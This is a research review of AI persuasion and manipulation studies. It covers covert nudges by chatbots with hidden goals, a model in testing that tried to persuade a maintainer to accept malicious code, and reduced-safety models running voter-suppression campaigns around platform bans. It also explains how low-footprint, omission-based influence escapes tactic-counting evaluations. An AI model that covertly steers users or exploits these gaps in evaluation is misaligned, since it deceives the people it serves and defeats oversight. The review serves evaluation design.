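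Velez and colleagues randomised the version of the chatbot, not the number of covert arguments, so we can't tell these two possibilities apart by comparing the groups. The abstract doesn't report how many covert messages each person received or whether participants noticed them.

The chat records could help separate the two. The covert and unmodified chatbots behave identically until the topic first comes up, so the people who raise it in each group should be comparable, and an analyst could compare only them. But if one person in 20 raised the topic, each group would have only about 50 such people, and reliably detecting even a 21-point difference takes about 90 per group.

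The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That follows whether the pushes were weak or rare, since political views barely moved in either case. The difference matters a great deal for the savings app, because its assistant has a chance to persuade the saver every time they look at a fund. The saver is fairly safe if covert arguments are weak, but not if they are strong and seldom come up in ordinary chat.

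### Feeling an influence without resisting it

A saver might notice that the assistant keeps mentioning the technology fund, object to this, and resist by not buying the fund. People can do any of these without the others. For example, a saver may notice the repetition without minding it, or may object and still buy the fund.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found that people who felt more influenced by an AI did not resist it more. They asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4, and rank the companies again. The companies were real but anonymous, and each came with a case for and a case against. The AI openly argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, and they rotated the assigned ranking through all six possible orders.

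The AI used the same evidence and the same six stages with everyone, but for half of the participants it also tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, age and income. In that half, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% in the other half. That is a difference of 24 percentage points, or about one extra changed ranking for every four people. Everyone talked to an AI, so this difference measures what personalisation adds, not the AI's whole effect.

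Some people changed their ranking without moving closer to the AI's. The researchers measured change by adding up how many places each company moved, so swapping the top two counts as 2 and the largest possible change is 4. Personal arguments increased the average change by 0.70 places and the average movement towards the AI's ranking by 0.50, so about 70% of the extra movement was towards the AI's ranking. Personal arguments made no detectable difference to how likely people said they were to invest in each company, and nobody had to invest any money.

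The personalised conversations were slightly shorter, averaging 11.6 messages instead of 12.6, so the AI gained influence without a longer conversation. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, personal details made little difference. One likely reason is that income and age directly affect how much risk an investor should take, but usually matter less to whether a policy is good.

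Participants could tell that the AI was using their details. They rated the advice as much more tailored (5.57 out of 7, compared with 3.39) and said it had influenced them more, but they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. Those who started furthest from the AI's ranking moved the most towards it, but judged its advice less correct. Part of that movement is mechanical, because somebody who already agrees with the AI can't move closer.

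Rahman and colleagues asked about influence only after people had ranked the companies again. Someone who has just changed their mind may work out from the change that the AI influenced them. So the experiment shows that people can recognise influence afterwards, but not that they noticed it in time to resist and chose not to. It also isn't clear that they should have resisted, since all the rankings were defensible.

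People may also feel influenced without knowing what the influence was for. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) describe their research on chatbots that insert advertisements into replies. Participants tended not to notice the advertisements, yet many said the AI had affected their decisions. The analysts in the coin-flip trial rarely mentioned the agent, but they were explaining their choices, not rating its influence.

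Whether people object to advice is also a poor guide to how much it influences them. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it just as much. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report experiments with 3,996 Americans in which language models were told to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against it. A company that relied on user ratings to detect this kind of influence would therefore rank the misleading chatbot higher.

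*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) measured objections directly by asking 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign had contacted them. People judged the contact more harshly when it came from an AI and when its purpose was to persuade. Nobody in the study talked to a campaign chatbot, so it can't show whether those who objected would have resisted persuasion by one.

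### Labels and warnings

People who don't notice an influence could be told about it, and several governments have proposed or passed laws that require labels on AI-generated content. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes a test of such labels by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues. They showed 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument about a policy, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved support by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this shift, although 92% of people said they believed the labels.

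This is good evidence that naming an AI as the author doesn't weaken a message. It is less useful as evidence about labels in general, because "expert AI model" is partly a recommendation, few people have strong feelings about the topics, and the data come from 2024. The label also didn't include any information about what the author wanted.

Other experiments have told people more, or told them something different.

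| What people learned | Result |
|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message (Gallegos and colleagues) | No detectable difference |
| The AI will try to persuade you | No detectable difference |
| Your partner is an AI, not a person | More persuasion |
| The AI is biased against your party | Less persuasion |
| A warning just as the manipulation happens | Less compliance |

*Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Telling people what the AI was trying to do did not detectably weaken its effect, and neither did roughly halving the length of its replies. The total effect was around 12 points, and the estimates for comparable versions of the AI were uncertain by about four points either way. A warning could therefore have reduced the effect by a fifth without the study detecting it.

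Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, explains how telling people they are talking to an AI can backfire. Participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought their partner was a chatbot and others a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many believed that an AI's position is fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* similarly reports that people were more open to an opposing political message when they thought an AI had sent it.

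Some warnings reduce an AI model's influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against the person's party made it less persuasive. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people rarely detected manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less when warned as they occurred. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson gave people some protection.

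Giving people a reason to distrust the adviser may not be enough to make a warning work. DiGiuseppe and Robison's party warning did work, but the "sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment and the warnings about biased writing suggestions had no clear effect. Political loyalty may explain the difference. The party warning also made people less receptive to accurate corrections, so more resistance isn't always better.

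### How long the effects last

Small pushes can add up in one person only if the earlier ones haven't worn off. The best data come from open conversations.

| Experiment | When the researchers asked again | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Five weeks | About 40% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | About 15% |

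Some effects of AI persuasion seem to last a month or more. Rahman and colleagues cite work in which conversations with an AI cut belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that chatbots reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points and that the effect persisted for a month. Costello and colleagues found that after people had been argued into a conspiracy theory, a later correction could reverse the effect, so whether an effect lasts depends on what people hear afterwards as well as on how much time passes.

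Fading may have hidden part of the covert effect in the eight-week experiment, because some of the arguments were weeks old by the end. Suppose that effects shrink by the same proportion each week and that 40% is left after a month, which is a rate of about 0.21 a week. If the arguments were spread evenly over eight weeks, the share of their combined effect remaining at the end would be

(1 − e^(−0.21 × 8)) / (0.21 × 8) = 0.48

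Fading could therefore have reduced an effect of 2 points to the 1 point the researchers measured, but it can't explain the gap between 1 and 21 points.

The same assumption puts a ceiling on what repeated pushes can do. If each month's pushes add 1 point and 40% of the existing effect survives to the next month, the total approaches

1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.7 points

and stays there however long the pushing continues. The ceiling may be too low, because the follow-up after five to ten months suggests that fading slows down. At a constant rate, only about 1% would be left after five months, not 15%. If a small part of every push is permanent, the effects will keep accumulating, though slowly.

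All of this concerns opinions, not completed purchases.

### Whether anybody will listen

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to politics. Unlike voters, people in experiments have agreed to take part, and they pay attention to long messages and mostly trust the source. In the 2026 midterm elections, one campaign that used AI chatbots for text messages found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, a figure Tadepalli takes from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. Simon likewise thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the research, mentions a case in which 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

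If everyone who replied to the campaign's texts had moved by 21 points, as after the open conversation in the eight-week experiment, the effect on all the targeted voters would have been

0.017 × 21 = 0.36 points

Counting only those who stayed for an hour lowers this to between 0.04 and 0.07 points. Both figures are smaller than the 1-point effect of covert arguments in a chatbot that people were already using. An open conversation with a 21-point effect would have to reach about 5% of people to match that. People's limited attention is therefore a strong reason to doubt that openly persuasive chatbots are dangerous, but a much weaker reason to doubt the danger of covert influence from an assistant they already use.

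Tadepalli's evidence from election results is less convincing. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. But AI-generated advertisements differ from persuasive conversations. Many things also cause four-point polling errors, so a one-point AI effect could easily have gone undetected. OpenAI's reports on influence operations are better evidence about reach. None of the five operations in its first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

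Trials run during real election campaigns don't settle either question. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes chatbot conversations of about six minutes that moved American voters' support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, more than typical video advertisements. Science Media Centre Spain points out that the participants were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment with a chatbot, and that the researchers did not measure how anyone voted.

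People who worry more about AI influence reply that a future system wouldn't have to win anyone's attention. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online discussion, raises the possibility of an AI that reaches a person directly and through their allies and social media, until it shapes most of what they see. No experiment has tested anything like this. A nearer concern is influence on a single person in a key position. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how, during the institute's own testing, a model working on a cyber security challenge tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute notes that such cases don't show how effective the influence is. But an attack of this kind needs only one person to agree,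 so average effects and response rates are of little use in assessing it.

### One point across many people

In a vote between two options, each changed vote takes one from one side and adds one to the other, so a shift of 1 point moves the margin by 2. That would turn a defeat by 49.5% to 50.5% into a victory by the same margin. If only 40% of voters used the assistant, the shift would be 0.4 points, enough to overturn a margin of less than 0.8 points, but most elections aren't that close. The calculation also counts a changed opinion about a policy as a changed vote, which probably overstates the effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that campaign advertisements move vote choice by 0.7 points, which is not clearly different from zero.

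The calculation also assumes that all the pushes point the same way. In general,

net shift = effect × (share pushed one way − share pushed the other way)

If an assistant pushes 60% of people towards an option and 40% away from it, a 1-point effect in each direction becomes a net shift of 0.2 points. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment argued against whatever each person already believed. If such a chatbot changed one mind in every 100 in a population split 55 to 45 on the policy, overall support would shift by only 0.1 points.

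An operator can easily make every copy of an assistant push in the same direction by giving them all the same hidden instruction. Without one, the pushes share a direction only if the model has a consistent lean and that lean affects people. The evidence on political views is mixed. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that models changed people's views when told to argue for a side, but that their natural lean had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations shifted opinions even when the model had no instruction to persuade.

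Financial advice gives a clearer example of pushes in one direction. In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil randomly assigned some of about 4,000 Americans to talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes (*What Would Jeeves Do?*, 2026). Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Cutting back may well have been sensible for each household. But if millions of households get the same advice in the same month, total spending could fall noticeably, even though none of them would find the advice unusual.

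## What current manipulation evaluations record and what they miss

Researchers who test AI models for manipulation generally ask how a model influences people and whether it harms them, not how many interventions it makes. This is in line with most definitions of manipulation, under which an assistant that gives sensible advice to spend less isn't manipulating anyone, however many households take the advice.

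There is a good argument for leaving the number of interventions out of the definition of manipulation. An assistant that sends a saver ten accurate messages about a technology fund may have done nothing wrong, while one that invents a midnight deadline has deceived the saver in a single sentence. A definition based on the number of interventions would misjudge both cases. The number can still matter to a tester, because a single sentence is easier to miss than ten messages.

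Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide the harm of manipulation into two parts. Manipulation does "process harm" whenever it undermines a person's ability to reason, even if the person's beliefs and actions don't change. It does "outcome harm" if it also leads the person to a belief or action against their own interests. The researchers estimate process harm by how often a model's replies contain listed manipulative tactics (propensity), and outcome harm by how far people's beliefs and actions change (efficacy).

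The researchers give two reasons for measuring propensity before a model's release. First, developers can observe the model's replies at that stage but not what its users will later do. Second, if tactics predict effects, developers could count tactics instead of running expensive experiments on people. The second reason depends on tactics predicting effects, and the researchers' own results are evidence against that.

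### An experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. People first rated their view from 0 to 100. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and the rest turned over cards with short arguments. In the finance experiments, three cards praised the promoted fund and three criticised the other.

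Both AI groups talked to a model with a hidden goal of moving them towards an assigned option. In one group, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the other, its instructions didn't mention tactics and prohibited deceiving people or inventing misinformation. This second version is much like the agent in the coin-flip trial.

Afterwards, people rated their view again. The researchers counted people as having switched if they started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. They counted people who already agreed, or were neutral, as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People could then sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and give up part of a small bonus to support a campaign group, invest, or try a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

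The money outcomes in finance and health record commitment to whichever option the person ended up preferring, so only the changes in belief show movement towards the target option. A saver who resisted the AI and staked the bonus on a mostly steady portfolio counts the same as one who gave in and staked it on the technology fund.

### Far fewer tactics, nearly the same effect

A language model acting as a judge checked each reply in the public policy conversations for eight tactics:

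- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- vilifying an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

The model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use tactics, and in 8.8% without those instructions. The table gives the outcomes, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

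| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
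| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: gave up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In public policy, no outcome differed significantly between the two AI groups. Compared with the cards, the AI that was not instructed to use tactics raised the share of people who switched sides by 14 percentage points, or about one extra person in seven. With that instruction, the AI raised it by 18 points.

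Tactics can't easily explain most of this. Suppose that each conversation had five replies and that tactics turned up in them independently. Then the share of conversations containing at least one tactic would be

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ = 37% without the instructions

1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵ = 84% with them

If tactics explained the AI's whole advantage over the cards, the first group's effect should have been a bit under half of the second group's. It was about four-fifths, so much of the advantage probably came from other things the AI did, such as answering objections and supplying facts.

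The tactics may still have an effect. The 95% interval for the difference in switching runs from about −3 to 10 points, so they could have added a good deal. Akbulut and colleagues compared the two AI groups on four outcomes in each of three domains, and the group with tactics came out at least slightly ahead in all twelve comparisons. The same people contributed to several outcomes, so the comparisons aren't independent, but the pattern looks more like a small effect than none.

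Three of the twelve differences were significant. In finance, the share of people who strengthened their view rose by 7 points when the AI was instructed to use tactics. In health, that share rose by 9 points and the share who switched rose by 14. Without the instructions, the AI did worse than the cards in health, and the shortfall was significant for the share who strengthened their view.

The judge counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how many more the health group saw, and the health result is a weaker case for counting tactics than it looks. The instructions to use tactics also seem to have changed more than the number of tactics. Participants in the health experiments rated the AI as more knowledgeable when it had these instructions (3.32 out of 5, against 2.78) and as more helpful (3.16 against 2.71). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in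 caution about health made it dull and repetitive. Being told to use tactics may have made it livelier as well as more manipulative.

The researchers also looked for links between particular tactics and changes of view. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those in which the model vilified an out-group or cast doubt on institutions tended to produce more. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number they tested. A model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it worked. Still, a developer who added up all eight tactics would be combining some associated with more influence and some associated with less.

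Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pool everyone in a country, including people who saw only the cards, so they show that people in different countries respond differently to one-sided material, but not that the AI's own effect differs.

### Other tests by developers

Google published efficacy results from this method when it released Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, and the paper by Akbulut and colleagues later added the counts of tactics. Other developers have tested persuasion or manipulation in quite different ways.

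The earliest test from a major developer used one message per person. In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a study with 3,832 participants. They rated their support for a claim such as "emotional AI companions should be regulated" from 1 to 7, read a roughly 250-word argument for it, and then rated their support again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's best model, shifted ratings about as much as arguments by other participants. The models were most persuasive when allowed to make up facts, although fabrication gave no advantage in the later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

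Because each person read a single argument, this was closer to a test of low-footprint influence than most later work, but its control group was poor. The control arguments tried to refute undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and people's ratings hardly moved. Someone who has never thought about AI companies might easily go from 4 to 5 just because they were asked twice. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed a group who rated the same claims twice without reading an argument.

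Benchmarks use no human participants. DarkBench, for example, checks single replies for patterns such as flattery or trying to keep the user talking. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation involves two parties, so a benchmark can record an attempt but not whether it works.

Anthropic's recent tests deal with propaganda campaigns rather than individual decisions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with those models in September, sets two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of an influence campaign that would normally take several skilled people. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over the long term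 without the target's awareness.

Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training on simulated social media platforms. In one scenario, the model had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it had to inflame divisions between demographic groups. The software banned accounts and limited posting, so the model had to work around these obstacles over several simulated weeks. Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 in the first scenario and 28.5 in the second, up from 24 and 23.5 for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The ordinary version of Mythos 5.1 refused both tasks.

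These scores fall in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model scored close to the test's maximum, and Claude simulated its targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, puts that model slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the same kind of test. According to the contents list of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for Mythos 5.2 also has a section on malicious influence campaigns.

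The campaign test becomes harder with more fake personas, more platforms and longer campaigns. This is sensible for detecting propaganda operations, but the test provides very little information about whether a model can change one person's decision with one remark, even though the Tier 2 definition includes influence without the target's awareness.

Another test in the September report comes closer to measuring whether a model leans toward one side. Anthropic gives the model 1,350 pairs of political requests from opposing sides, such as requests to argue for and against a policy, and another copy of Claude grades whether both got equally thorough answers. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3% of pairs, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. But the test covers only political requests, so it would miss a model that is fair about immigration yet recommends yield per hectare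 to every analyst who asks.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities require extra safeguards. It said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour and its usage policies, including limits on political campaigning. Such rules can stop an openly partisan campaign, but a company can't enforce them against a bias it has no way of detecting.

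### The harm thresholds in European rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them or others. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same requirement of significant harm.

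None of these conditions sets a minimum number of interventions, so a single deceptive sentence could break the law. But the harm threshold excludes a lot of low-footprint influence. Moving a saver with £1,000 from one legitimate fund to another would rarely cause significant harm. Both options in the coin-flip trial were defensible, so it would be hard to identify anyone harmed by the agent's lean. According to a recital to the Act, harms can accumulate over time. This might cover many small pushes on one person, but a regulator would still have to show that they added up to significant harm.

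A randomised experiment is best suited to addressing the requirement that people would have decided differently. But it can't identify whose decisions changed, so it would help more in a case about an app's users as a whole than in a claim by one of them.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. It describes the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This covers a bias that reaches millions of savers, and perhaps a well-placed suggestion to a minister, but not an assistant that misleads a few hundred ordinary customers of one firm.

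There is also a practical gap between the law and any experiment. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm, so they measure small, mostly pretend losses instead. The experiment can't show whether an AI that persuades people to stake £1 on a fictitious fund would also persuade them to give up their pensions.

### Whether a small footprint escapes

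If a tester ran the eight-tactic judge on the coin-flip agent, the agent's propensity score would probably be close to zero, because its arguments were honest and concerned statistical methods. Yet analysts chose the option it favored 86% of the time. This kind of test would miss an honest-sounding lean, because the lean influences people by leaving out the case for the other option, and none of the eight tactics covers omission.

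A rare tactic would also be hard to detect. In simulated conversations where the model's only job was to help the user decide, the judge flagged 1.9% of replies. If those were mostly false alarms, a model that used a tactic once in a hundred replies would be hard to distinguish from one that never did. The score would be the same whether the model used the tactic in idle chat or just as the saver was choosing a fund.

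The judge is reliable only when the tactic is obvious, so it is weakest on short, ambiguous remarks. It was right on 94.8% of the examples that experts had labelled as clear cases. On harder examples, drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy against human raters fell to 57.3%. People also find these harder cases difficult. On a small sample, experts' agreement with the judge was only slightly better than chance (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their agreement with lay raters was no better than chance (−0.046).

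Measuring outcomes avoids the need for a list of tactics, but the design by Akbulut and colleagues has two features that hide small interventions. The first is the minimum of five exchanges. This ensures that people have a real conversation, but the study then measures only the combined effect of everything in it. The data would look the same if a single sentence in the first reply had caused the whole effect.

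The other comparison is with the one-sided cards, which cancels out anything that persuades equally well on a card and in a conversation. If both the cards and the AI mention that the technology fund might gain 25% in a good year, and this alone persuades many savers, the experiment will find no effect of mentioning it.

Measured by odds ratios against the cards, the AI with tactics strengthened people's views far more in finance (4.76) than in policy (1.46) or health (1.04). Yet the share of people who strengthened their view after talking to it was lowest in finance, at 49%, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health. The odds ratio is much higher in finance than in health because the cards strengthened the views of only 17% of people in finance, compared with 58% in health. The health cards were reviews by people who had tried the supplements, and Akbulut and colleagues accept that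 this may have made them more convincing. So the conclusion that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health depends partly on how convincing the cards were.

### What a test of outcomes can catch

One reply is that a randomised test of outcomes will reveal a large effect however small its cause. The tester doesn't have to know which sentence mattered, or whether it appears on any list of tactics. In the public policy experiment, more than nine in ten replies from the AI that wasn't instructed to use manipulative tactics contained none, yet the share of people it moved was 14 percentage points higher than the share moved by the cards. The coin-flip trial found a very large effect with only 50 people.

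This reply is largely right. Some current evaluations can detect low-footprint influence, but those that examine a model's responses without measuring people's decisions miss it. These evaluations, which include the benchmarks and the propensity half of Google's method, are also the cheapest to run on every new model.

Tests of outcomes have blind spots of their own, including small effects. Each group in the policy experiments had about 500 people who might switch sides. By the formula in the section on measures, and with about 40% switching, the smallest difference that groups of this size can reliably detect is

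√(16 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 500) = 0.088

or about 9 percentage points, far above the 1.4-point average for nudges in government trials.

A tester also has to measure the right decision. Recording only the final recommendation in the coin-flip trial would have missed most of the agent's influence. If the assistant in the savings app changes how people judge funds, a test that records only one purchase could miss the effect on later purchases.

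The tester also has to run the system that people use. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a goal they had chosen, so their results show what the model can do for an operator who wants to influence people. The results can't show whether a particular app contains a hidden instruction, or whether the model favours certain options without being told to.

A large effect also doesn't establish manipulation, since the saver may have changed funds because of an accurate fact about fees. An evaluation therefore needs to record how the influence worked, but a list of eight tactics is too narrow for that. A judge could also note whether the assistant gave the strongest case for the alternative. Anthropic already scores whether its models acknowledge opposing views in political answers, and the same check would work for answers about funds or statistical methods.

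### Changes that would close the gap

Four changes to these experiments would make small interventions visible. Researchers have tried some version of each.

| Change | Tried so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned leans | The coin-flip trial | A standard test across models and tasks |
| Random numbers of messages | One message against six turns, for political opinions (Argyle and colleagues) | Several different numbers, with a real choice as the outcome |
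| A neutral control | Neutral chats (Hackenburg and colleagues) and a helpful agent (Sabour and colleagues) | Use alongside one-sided cards |
| Questions about awareness | Written explanations and general ratings | A question about each decision that can have a wrong answer |

Akbulut and colleagues already vary which option the AI promotes. The coin-flip trial's important addition was to place the lean inside a job that people wanted done, so the advice came as part of the work. A developer could do the same with other tasks, such as choosing a supplier or shortlisting job candidates. It could also run each task many times with no assigned lean and record which option the model favours. The coin-flip researchers have shown that this second step works, and it needs no human participants.

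Randomising the number of messages is the only one of the four that directly measures the effect of a small footprint. The assistant would send one, two or five messages, everybody would decide after the same length of time, and the experimenter would record the choice once, at the end, to avoid the stopping problem described earlier. Crossing three message counts with three leans (towards one fund, towards the other, and neither) makes nine groups. When about half of people choose each option, detecting a 10-point difference between any two groups takes 400 people in each, or

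9 × 400 = 3,600 people

This is about a third of the number who took part in the Google DeepMind experiments. Detecting 5-point differences would take 14,400 participants, which is more than that study had but not unreasonable for a company with a billion users.

The neutral control would be the easiest change. Akbulut and colleagues have already written instructions for their simulated conversations that tell the model to help the user reach a decision without pushing either way. Giving those instructions to a model that talks to real people would separate the effect of pushing from the effect of having a conversation. Keeping the cards as a fourth group would preserve the comparison between the AI and ordinary one-sided material.

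Questions about whether people notice manipulation need more thought. Akbulut and colleagues asked people whether the AI had given a "balanced and objective perspective". In the policy experiments, the average answer was 3.70 out of 5 for the AI with a hidden goal and 3.50 for the one also told to use tactics. Both averages are above the midpoint, towards "agree", although both versions were pushing one side. This suggests many people missed the push, but a rating of balance can't show how many.

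With randomly assigned leans, a tester could instead ask which option the assistant favoured and mark the answer right or wrong. If there are two options, a share s of people answers correctly, and everyone who didn't notice guesses at random, then

share who noticed = 2s − 1

If 60% name the right option, about 20% noticed. People may also work out the lean from their own change of mind, which would inflate this figure, so it is best to treat it as an upper estimate. If a lean shifts many choices but hardly anybody can name it, the tester has evidence of covert influence without finding a manipulative sentence.

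### Why simulated users are a poor substitute

Experiments on thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use AI models to simulate the participants. Simulated users are cheap, and researchers can expose them to things that would be wrong to try on people, such as a campaign to stop them from voting.

Tests with simulated users don't give an accurate count of manipulative tactics. When Akbulut and colleagues had a model play the user, 64.5% of the AI's replies contained such tactics when it was instructed to use them, and 22.3% did when it wasn't. With real people, the rates were 30.3% and 8.8%. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. They also say they could give the model more aggressive instructions in simulated conversations than their ethics rules allowed with people, which may explain part of the gap.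 A developer with only the simulated figures would have overestimated how often the model uses these tactics with people by a factor of more than two.

Simulated users are even less suitable for measuring efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs a level of expertise and a level of resistance, and told the less resistant ones that they tended to accept the assistant's advice. They used these conversations only to count tactics, which is fair. If they had also measured changes of belief, the results would have reflected those instructions.

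Leaving such instructions out doesn't solve the problem, because the model's own tendencies then affect how it plays the role. In its 2024 study, Anthropic had models rate the persuasiveness of arguments in place of people, and the ratings did not correlate well with human judgments. Anthropic suggested that models may be biased toward their own arguments, too easily swayed, or lacking in the social understanding the task requires. Models have improved greatly since then, but in September 2026 Anthropic still declined to treat success against simulated targets as evidence of success against people. Only tests with people can show whether a person comes to trust the model or still holds a new belief weeks later.

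Errors in simulated users matter more when the interventions are short. If a simulated user is slightly too easy to persuade, the measured effect of a long argument will be a little off, but the measured effect of a single sentence can come entirely from that error. Developers could check for this by running the same short interventions on simulated users and on a few thousand people, then using the simulation only for the kinds of decision where the results agree.
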